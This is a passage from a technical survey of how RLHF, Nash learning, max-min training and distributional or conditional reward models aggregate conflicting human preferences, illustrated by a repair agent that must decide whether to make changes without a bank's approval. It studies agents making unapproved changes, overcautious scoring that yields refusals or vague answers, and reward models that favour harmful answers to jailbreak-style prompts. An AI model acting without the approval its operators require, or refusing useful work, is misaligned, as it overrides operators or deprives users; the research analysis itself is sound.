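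In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much the choice of comparisons matters. They estimated how satisfying respondents found each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear as an opponent. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136 (9%). The sampling made no difference to the ranking for most questions, but a developer with thousands of kinds of request would have many where it did.

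### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning removes the single score. The developer trains a model to predict, for any two responses, what share of judges would prefer the first, and then treats training as a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies respond to the same request, and a randomly drawn judge picks the winning response. The goal is the game's equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. In practice, the AI model being trained plays against versions of itself, as Halpern and colleagues describe.

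For one request with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. If one response beats every other head to head, the rule always picks it. The rule is called a lottery because it picks at random when majorities run in a circle. Suppose three equal groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Any fixed choice loses to another option, so the equilibrium picks each option a third of the time. Unlike with Borda, adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, although adding near-copies can.

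Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches the lowest possible distortion, and the argument is short. Write $U$ for average satisfaction. The curve in the Bradley–Terry formula is steepest in the middle, with slope $s/4$, and flattens towards the ends. It therefore lies between straight lines, which gives

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; s\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\,U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

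Let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore $U(y)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times $U(x)$, the same bound as before, which is 2.53 for $s=5$. The proof for Borda uses the inequality twice, because Borda compares each response with an average opponent rather than the best one. The Nash guarantee still holds under a KL limit, since the rival in the game is subject to the same limit.

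This guarantee applies to average satisfaction and does not protect the banks. In the 60–40 split between start-ups and banks, A beats every alternative head to head. Nash learning therefore makes the agent act without asking in every incident, including those at banks, whereas ordinary RLHF without a penalty would choose C. If the banks become the majority, the agent switches to B, with no range of splits in between where the compromise wins.

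This comparison of the rules gives each group 3 points for its first choice, 2 for its second, 1 for its third and 0 for its last. A averages 1.8 points and C 2.0. Nash learning loses a tenth of the best average, which is well within its guarantee, and the banks bear the whole loss.

Less consistent judges would help the banks. If we rescale the points to run from 0 to 1, A still beats C at $s=5$, by about 52 to 48. At $s=1$, C beats A by about 51 to 49, because the banks' strong dislike of A affects the frequencies more than the start-ups' mild preference for it.

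Nash learning doesn't reliably avoid bland compromises either. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Satisfaction is 4 for a strong favourite, 1 for a medium summary and 0 otherwise. Short and long summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative, so Borda ranks them first and Nash learning would produce only medium summaries.

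Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both methods can let a bare majority decide everything. They want each group's first choice to get a probability roughly in line with the group's share. In the purest version, the agent follows the first choice of a randomly drawn judge, so it would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. The shares this rule needs can't be worked out from pooled comparisons. If half the judges rank the options A, C, B and half B, C, A, every pair splits evenly and half the judges put A first. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them C, A, B and half B, A, C, but then nobody puts A first.

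Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares the data allow and build a policy close to those shares. In the repair example, A's share of first choices can't exceed 60%, because that is how often it beats each rival. Likewise, B and C can have at most 40% each and D none. The method also has a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's winner.

Proportional shares make sense for recommending films, where variety over many evenings is a benefit, but they suit the repair agent badly. If the agent draws at random, start-ups average 1.8 points and banks 1.2, and both groups would be better off if it always chose C.

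### Max-min training

A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group can make that the target. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an early version. It trains a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each training step calculates every group's average score under the current model, finds the lowest-scoring group, and adjusts the model to raise that group's score.

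The developer has to choose the number of groups and record which comparisons came from the same person, but doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts all of that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, half from each of two groups with different preferences. After four rounds every user was in the right group, though two equal groups with distinct preferences are about the easiest case to sort.

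Their other experiments show that a single reward model can fail to learn a minority's preferences. With equal numbers of users from the two groups, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a small open model, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the untrained version, judging by each group's preferences. Across three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the answers from max-min training 56% to 60% of the time. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the figure was 45% to 46%. The majority did about as well under either method. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the minority's gain is larger.

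The groups' wishes in these tests were at least partly compatible. In an experiment with GPT-2, an older model, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF, which uses a single reward model, produced positive but wordy text, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short. That is a real improvement, because it met the minority's wish with almost no loss to the majority. Other wishes are incompatible, such as wanting an agent to act without asking and wanting it to ask before every change.

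With the points above, A and B each leave one group with 0, D gives everyone 1, and C gives everyone 2. Max-min training therefore selects C, everyone's second choice, regardless of the groups' sizes. This protects the banks, but if start-ups make up 99% of customers, choosing C instead of A lowers the average from 2.97 points to 2.

Shirali and colleagues raise the more basic objection that comparisons depend only on differences in satisfaction. Adding 3 points to all of the banks' scores wouldn't change any choices, but the banks would then get 3 points from A, the same as the start-ups. A's minimum would rise from 0 to 3, while C's would stay at 2, because start-ups get 2 from it. Max-min training would now choose A on the same evidence. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' satisfaction gives the same ranking for every set of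 scores consistent with the choices. Their result also rules out Nash welfare, which multiplies people's satisfaction together and is unrelated to Nash learning.

A developer can still use max-min training, but has to decide what counts as zero for each group. One natural choice is the group's satisfaction with the model before training. Setting this zero point is a judgement about fairness, which collecting more comparisons won't settle. The choice matters most if one group is hard to please under every policy, because training would then keep prioritising that group even when its gains were tiny and everyone else's losses were large.

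Later work has found other difficulties. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive way to combine models trained on different preferences, lists max-min training among methods with notable practical limitations. Shirali and colleagues note that a related method, which also sorts users into types during training, is complex, lacks guarantees, and cannot identify the types from the data without extra assumptions.

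### What one comparison per person hides

Max-min training requires data on who disagrees with whom, which anonymous comparisons don't contain. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe three populations that all produce a 50–50 split. In the first, every judge chooses at random. In the second, half the judges always choose A and the other half always choose B. In the third, the judges have no preference but must pick one. Each case needs a different remedy, but any test that uses only anonymous two-way choices to distinguish two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

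Asking the same person the same question twice separates random choice from lasting disagreement. If everyone chooses at random, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict strangers. If the judges belong to two firm, equal camps, strangers disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate of disagreement between strangers minus the rate of self-contradiction measures lasting disagreement exactly. Adding a "no preference" button reveals ties that a forced choice hides.

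They tested the method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given the person's type. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm preferences. Asking twice also can't reveal a mistake that someone makes consistently. The testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study might well have approved it again.

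Repeated questions show how much people disagree about one pair of responses. But to apply max-min or a similar rule to new responses, a developer needs to know how satisfaction with any response varies across the population. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out what is needed to learn this. They represent each response as a list of numbers $\phi$ and each person as a list of weights $\theta$, so that the person's satisfaction with the response is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi$.

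Under their assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the best average. The developer asks each person about a pair of responses that differ in a random direction $q$, for example "faster but with fewer updates". If a person has weights $\theta$, averaging $q$ over all the questions they would answer "yes" gives a vector in the direction of $\theta$. Averaging over many people who each answer one question therefore gives the population's average weights.

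The same data provide no information about inequality. Suppose half the population has weights $\theta$ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. Every question then splits 50–50, whatever $\theta$ is. The population could be divided over speed and indifferent to updates, or divided over updates and indifferent to speed, and the answers would look identical. No voting rule could therefore use these answers to identify and avoid divisive responses.

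Two linked comparisons per person solve this. If the population is divided over speed, a person who picks the faster response in one pair will usually pick the faster one in the next. If it is divided over updates, the two answers will be correlated differently. Ge and colleagues prove that these patterns determine the entire distribution of weights, so the developer could apply any rule based on satisfaction. A single answer per person is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong or weak, and this holds for almost any definition of "strong".

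These results need strong assumptions. Satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Each person's weights must also have the same overall length, so no group can care ten times as much as another about everything. These assumptions let Ge and colleagues recover the best average, which earlier proofs showed that comparisons alone don't determine. The weighted sum also fixes everyone's zero point, which removes the ambiguity that Shirali and colleagues found in max-min, though real feedback won't fully settle either problem.

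Other researchers have found similar benefits from richer questions in different models. Halpern and colleagues mention asking people to pick the best of three responses and timing how long they take. An and Du treat the form of the question, the instructions to judges, and the choice of responses to show them as parts of ballot design.

Shirali and colleagues used linked answers to improve direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Two labels from the same person let them estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for that variation. They also studied the richest possible data, where someone from every group judges every pair. A DPO-style method can then learn the true average, but it learns only from pairs on which all the groups agree.

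This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, though it may seem backwards. Suppose the start-ups' score for A is 1 higher than for C, and the banks' is 2 lower. Each group sometimes chooses against its own preference, so the two sometimes agree. When they do, they choose C about 2.7 times as often as A, because the odds depend on the sum of the two differences, which is −1. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, a method of this kind can find the right average only if it ignores the disagreements. On chatbot data with three simulated groups, their method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. A developer who doesn't want to waste data can train one reward model per group and average their scores, but this requires training and storing more models.

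### The limits of one shared behaviour

The rules differ a good deal in what they do with the same start-ups and banks. The points in this table are for the 60–40 split:

| Rule | Choice at 60–40 | Choice at 70–30 | Start-ups' points | Banks' points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (RLHF without a penalty) | C | A | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Nash learning | A | A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Random judge's first choice | A 60%, B 40% | A 70%, B 30% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
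| Max-min | C | C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Separate behaviour for each group | A or B | A or B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A voting rule can find a good compromise if one exists, and otherwise determine who gives way. C seems the best choice for a developer who must ship a single default for this agent, and max-min selects it most dependably. But this depends on C being available and on both groups liking it nearly as much as their favourite.

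Some incidents offer no such compromise because nobody can undo any of the possible changes. C is then the same as B, which leaves A, B and D. With the same points as before, max-min training would toss a coin between A and B, because that gives each group 1.5 points on average and D gives only 1. The banks would then get unapproved changes in half of these incidents, and a bank's regulator would look at each incident rather than the average.

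No voting rule can achieve the result in the last row of the table, because that requires the agent to behave differently for different customers. Distortion doesn't include the satisfaction lost by using one policy for everyone, because it compares a method only with the best single policy. With a 60–40 split, RLHF without a penalty and max-min training both choose the best single policy and so have no distortion, but every customer still gets a second choice.

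## Reward models that predict a range of judgements

Before a developer can treat start-ups and banks differently, it has to know which requests they disagree about how to handle. An ordinary reward model doesn't show this because it gives each response a single score. A middling score could mean that every judge finds the response acceptable, or that most judges love it and the rest would ban it. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, so this kind of disagreement appears as a wide spread. This is worth the effort only if much of the disagreement in real feedback reflects lasting differences between people rather than carelessness.

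### How much disagreement is real

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual judgements behind two public datasets that had previously contained only merged labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of two points or more as a significant preference. They called a pair diverging if judges preferred different responses and at least one judge had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

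The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
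| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, so Zhang and colleagues reject the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. They inferred these causes from the texts without asking the judges. When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs independently, their agreement was only moderate (about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The most common cause in both datasets was length, which is a matter of taste. The figures therefore show that divided feedback is common, but they provide little evidence about conflicts as serious as the one between start-ups and banks.

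Some of the disagreement arises because individuals judge inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements of harm varied within a theme, compared with a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than random, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of careless judges that a developer could remove.

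People who pick different winners may still see the responses similarly. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared 21 pairs of responses that the researchers had selected for disagreement. They agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on individual attributes 92.8%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how much each attribute matters. However, the sample is tiny, and a high average can hide disagreement about the most important attributes. When AI judges in the same study chose different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time on whether the final answer was correct.

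### Predicting a mean and a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who applied the Borda theorem to hidden context, also proposed a way to detect its effects, which they call distributional preference learning. In its mean-and-variance form, the reward model produces two numbers for each response $a$: an average score $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$. Together they describe a bell curve of the scores that different judges might give. The model predicts a comparison by drawing one score from each response's curve and seeing which is higher:

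$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $x$. As with ordinary reward models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice.

Suppose $a$'s mean is 0.2 higher than $b$'s. If both spreads are 1, the model predicts that 56% of judges prefer $a$. If both are 0.1, it predicts 92%. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict 56%, but only by moving the two scores closer together, because its formula assumes the same amount of noise for every response.

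Training sets the spreads according to how often judges contradict the prediction. If a judge picks $b$ in this example, the loss is 2.54 with the narrow spreads and 0.81 with the wide ones. If the judge picks $a$, the loss is 0.08 with the narrow spreads and 0.59 with the wide ones. Narrow spreads therefore fit better where judges agree, and wide spreads where they don't. Collecting more comparisons won't make a wide spread disappear, because the spread represents variation between judgements, not a shortage of data.

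The categorical form uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each. If $\hat p(u_i \mid a)$ is the probability that $a$ gets score $u_i$, the loss for a judge who prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log\left[\sum_{u_i>u_j}\hat p(u_i\mid a)\,\hat p(u_j\mid b)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{u_i=u_j}\hat p(u_i\mid a)\,\hat p(u_j\mid b)\right]$$

Unlike a bell curve, this kind of prediction can represent two camps. In the 60–40 split between start-ups and banks, let a first choice be worth 3 points and a last choice 0. The model could give A a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, give B the reverse, and put C at 2 and D at 1 with certainty. These predictions reproduce all six pairwise results exactly, which no set of four single scores can do.

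Other predictions fit the comparisons equally well. If the top score for A and B is 10 instead of 3, every predicted comparison stays the same, but A's average rises from 1.8 to 6 and overtakes C's. Predicting a distribution therefore doesn't recover how strong people's preferences are, because comparisons leave that out.

The mean-and-variance form has a related problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and spread by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. They address this by adding two coarse labels for each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds for these labels lie at scores of 1 and 3. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the lower threshold and a 16% chance of passing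 the upper one, its mean must be 2 and its spread 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 2 but the spread is 2.

In the paper's experiments, a plain mean-and-variance model did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model. One version with the extra labels, using HelpSteer3 data, raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but only from 60.9% to 61.4% on PPE-P, which tests predictions of human preferences. The extra labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may be knowledge passed on from those models.

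### Explained variance as a detector

A developer can use the predicted spreads to estimate how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a measure from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_a^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the average scores across responses. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each response's predicted range. If $r^2$ is close to 1, the response explains nearly all the variation in scores. A low value means that much of the variation comes from something missing from the reward model's input.

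With the 3-point scores above, the averages for A, B, C and D are 1.8, 1.2, 2 and 1, and their variance is 0.17. A and B each have an internal variance of 2.16, while C and D have none, so the average internal variance is 1.08. This makes $r^2$ about 0.14. For start-ups alone it would be 1, because they all agree on each option's score. With a top score of 10 instead of 3, the mixed population's $r^2$ would be 0.24, although the comparisons are identical. A developer should therefore compare values between datasets, using the same kind of model, and draw few conclusions from a single value.

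The original test, from 2023, used an Anthropic dataset with a known hidden context. Raters were instructed to pick the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but neither reward model received any information about which instruction the raters had followed. Both models had their lowest $r^2$ on the mixture of the two halves. The mean-and-variance model's $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture, while the categorical model's was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

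The researchers also tested how the mixture affected safety. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, paired a safe response to each with a harmful one, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. The cautious versions scored each response at the 1st percentile of its predicted range, the value that 99% of the range lies above.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
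|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer got a higher average score than the refusal because it was more helpful, but its scores had a wider spread because the two sets of raters had valued different things. Its 1st percentile was therefore lower. Predicting a distribution did not improve safety by itself, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they used average scores. The improvement came from using the cautious score, which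 did not reduce the categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness any further. These results only cover how the reward models scored answers, and a chatbot trained with them might behave differently.

### Finding the cases that divide people

The two sets of raters in that test followed different instructions, which probably made the conflict easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of model on disagreements that arose naturally. They compared random pairs of responses that divided raters with random pairs that raters agreed on, and measured how often a reward model ranked the divided pair as more divisive. Guessing would score 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair as the sign of division.

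| Reward model | Accuracy on preferences, MultiPref | Detection of divided pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy on preferences, HelpSteer2 | Detection of divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' version | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |

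The ordinary models detected disagreement among judges no better than chance, even when training included every judge's label. Two larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did no better, scoring 0.494 and 0.400. Training an agent on such scores would push it towards one side of a divided case about as firmly as if everyone agreed. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues detected some disagreement, but its accuracy on MultiPref dropped to barely above chance.

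The improved version makes two changes. First, it uses the strength of each preference and learns to predict what share of judges gave each answer. A difference in scores below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Second, it no longer assumes that a judge's scores for two responses are independent, and it estimates their correlation from how often judges called the pair a tie. Suppose the agent can do A with or without posting a log afterwards, and every judge prefers the log. Start-ups like both versions and banks dislike both, so the predicted scores for each version need a wide spread. If the two scores were drawn independently from these wide, overlapping ranges, the version without the log would often score higher.

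A detection score of 0.615 is still weak. If the model's divisiveness scores follow bell curves of equal width for divided and agreed pairs, a threshold that wrongly flags a fifth of the agreed pairs would catch only about a third of the divided ones. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 reached a detection score of 0.648, but its accuracy on preferences was slightly lower (0.659).

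*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found similar limits on three other datasets. Predicted variance correlated with actual variance at only about 0.3 to 0.45. The predictions bunched in the middle, so they understated the difference between items that raters agreed on and items they disputed. Models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often did better than models that predicted the variance directly, perhaps because the variance of a few ratings is very noisy.

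*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the most flexible recent method. Its reward model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. It repeats this 32 times for each response, and the resulting scores can form a distribution with any number of peaks. This suits a response like A better than a bell curve does, because a bell curve centred on 1.8 would wrongly imply that some judges gave A a moderate score.

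Wang and colleagues found such polarised ratings for about 24% of the responses in HelpSteer2, where some raters gave a low helpfulness score and others a high one. With only a handful of raters per response, some of these gaps will be due to chance. The model predicted a distribution with several peaks for 63.2% of the polarised responses, but also for 37.6% of those on which raters differed by at most one point. It predicted helpfulness ratings more accurately than a baseline that gave every response the dataset's overall distribution, but for correctness ratings the baseline did better on two of the three measures.

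### AI judges on divided cases

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to label training data and evaluate finished models. An ideal judge would call a tie or report a split where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge the instructions from a popular benchmark and found that it named a winner in 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of those where people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of the diverging pairs and 64.6% of those where people agreed, but the rate was 65% on the most sharply divided pairs.

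The judge also consistently favoured certain kinds of response. Where people were divided over whether the model should comply or refuse, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On unclear requests, the judge's scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for answers that asked for clarification. A developer who tested the repair agent with such a judge might conclude that an agent that checks first is worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, and they use their own reward model to find them.

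One possible cause is that training optimises language models to predict majority labels, especially when it rewards verifiably correct answers (*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, 2025). *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tries to correct this by fine-tuning AI judges to predict the whole distribution of human judgements.

Disagreement between people can also make AI judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three benchmarks that compare AI judges with a pooled human label. The judges often seemed to match or beat people, but people did better on all three benchmarks when the human baseline was properly matched. A pooled label is steadier than any one person's opinion, so agreeing with it is easier than agreeing with another individual.

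### Acting on a wide spread

A developer can leave divided cases out of training, or let the reward model abstain on them. When Wang and colleagues let theirs skip the 30% of helpfulness comparisons where the predicted ranges overlapped most, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. This works well for disputes about headings and bullet points. For the repair agent, it would remove most of the feedback about asking permission, and the agent would keep whatever habit it had before training, which might be A.

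Asking users what they want is often better, and a wide predicted spread could prompt the agent to do so, but start-ups dislike that interruption during an outage. It makes more sense to look for divisive kinds of request before release and give operators a setting for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly recommend that people read the high-spread cases to anticipate problems.

If the agent has to act without asking, it can use cautious scoring, which lowers the score of responses that divide people. A common formula is $\mu - \lambda\sigma$, where $\lambda$ sets the amount of caution. With the 3-point scores, A has a higher average than C once start-ups supply more than two-thirds of the judgements. With $\lambda = 1$, C scores higher until they supply about 93%. Scoring by the 1st percentile is much more cautious, and effectively gives a veto to any group that supplies more than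 1% of the judgements. It therefore resembles max-min training, except that nobody has to identify the groups.

A cautious agent can also choose a response that few people want. If nobody can undo any change during an incident, the agent is left with A, B and D. In the 60–40 split with $\lambda = 1$, A scores 0.33, B scores −0.27 and D scores 1. The agent therefore chooses D and hands over written instructions, because D is the only option that everyone rates the same, even though it has the lowest average satisfaction of the three. The chatbot equivalent would be a vague answer or a refusal. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested questions. But they warn that relying on refusals makes a system less useful and that apparent neutrality can hide biased framing.

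The best evidence against this worry comes from Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*. Their method doesn't retrain the model. It generates several candidate responses and gives each a cautious value

$$V = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is a judge's satisfaction and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to low ratings. For A in the 60–40 split, $\beta = 1$ gives 0.84, compared with an average of 1.8. One version of the method then takes all the candidates whose value is close to the best and picks the one with the smallest spread.

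The researchers had one group of raters inform the choice of responses and a separate group evaluate the chosen ones. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the average rating rose from 7.62 to 8.34 and the spread fell from 1.00 to 0.65. On the least contested fifth, 80 of 100 comparisons with the usual method were ties. Caution did not lower these raters' average ratings, as would be expected if it only replaced favourites with compromises. This is probably because the usual method picks the candidate with the highest estimated average, and that estimate is least reliable for controversial responses, so caution avoids some responses whose averages were overestimated. This benefit would shrink if the developer knew the true averages, as in the example with D.

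Automatic scores were less favourable. In one of the tests, the same method lowered the average reward on the most contested prompts from 5.79 to 5.49. Other recent results are positive but modest. With $\lambda = 0.4$, Wang and colleagues improved the accuracy of their selections by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting. Fang and colleagues found that scoring by lower quantiles selected better responses, although they measured quality with another reward model rather than human judgements.

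### What the spread leaves out

A wide spread can have different causes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined disputed labels in two safety datasets and found some where annotators had done the task incorrectly, some where the policy was ambiguous, and some where people held different values. Any of these can split the labels evenly, so a developer can't identify the cause from the spread alone.

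Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with a small set of models that vote, trained so that each response's share of the votes matches the share of people who preferred it. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to match those shares more closely than any single model that always picks a winner could. They stress that the models need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations produce the same shares.

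A reward model can predict the overall split of judgements correctly and still be wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equal-sized groups. In one group 80% choose an option, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. For the repair agent, a distributional reward model could correctly predict that 60% of judges want immediate action and 40% reject it, but it would predict the same split for identical requests from a bank and a start-up.

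## Reward models conditioned on the user, the operator or the situation

A conditional reward model scores a response using information about the user, the operator or the situation, as well as the request and the response. It can therefore give the same response to the same request different scores for a bank and a start-up. The added information can be a sentence that somebody wrote, such as "this operator is a bank", or something that software infers from the customer's earlier choices.

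### Two rankings from one model

The change to the formula is small. If $z$ is the context, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(a \succ b \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a,z)-r(b,z))}}$$

Training works as before, except that each record includes $z$. A conditional model can rank A first when $z$ is "start-up" and B first when $z$ is "bank", which no single ranking can do. Both groups can then get their first choice.

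This only works if the agent receives the context too. Suppose the developer tells the reward model which kind of operator is asking, but the agent sees only "the payment service is dropping requests". The agent has to use the same probabilities for everyone, so training pushes it towards the options with the best average score across both groups. At a 60–40 split, C averages 2.0 and A averages 1.8 on the earlier scale of 0 to 3. If the agent starts out equally likely to choose each option and the penalty constant $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal trained agent chooses C 88% of the time and A 12%. Banks would get unapproved changes in about one incident in eight, even though the reward model gives A the lowest score for every bank. An agent that does receive $z$ would almost always choose A for start-ups and B for banks.

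### Stating the context in words

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, describe an early large-scale version. InternLM2 is an open model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. Its developers had 2.4 million comparisons covering conversation, poetry, coding, mathematics and other fields, and some of the standards conflicted, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do. Meta had handled this conflict in Llama 2 by training separate reward models. The InternLM2 team trained only one, and placed a different system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) in front of each kind of data. They also trained a version without these prompts:

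| Test data | Accuracy without prompts | Accuracy with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation, first set | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Helpful conversation, second set | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Harmless conversation | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Reddit replies | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Mathematics | 72.1% | 77.2% |

The prompts helped least with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which was the team's main example. This may be because a reward model can usually detect a dangerous request without a label.

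During reinforcement learning, only the reward model received these prompts. This works when the request itself shows which standard applies, as a maths problem does. When a bank and a start-up send identical requests, the result is the agent described above, which chooses C or A without information about which one it is working for.

A dataset can test whether a reward model uses context only if the context determines which response is better. Context hardly matters in some datasets. Preference Bench includes a criterion for each comparison, but one reward model picked the right response 91.3% of the time without the criterion and 91.9% with it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, therefore built a dataset of preference reversals. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote requests, each with two responses and two contexts, and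 the better response in one context was the worse one in the other. One request was for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins and history suits a pupil in a nutrition class, while an essay about restaurant sales suits a pupil entering a business competition. A model that can't see the context will be right about half the time on this dataset.

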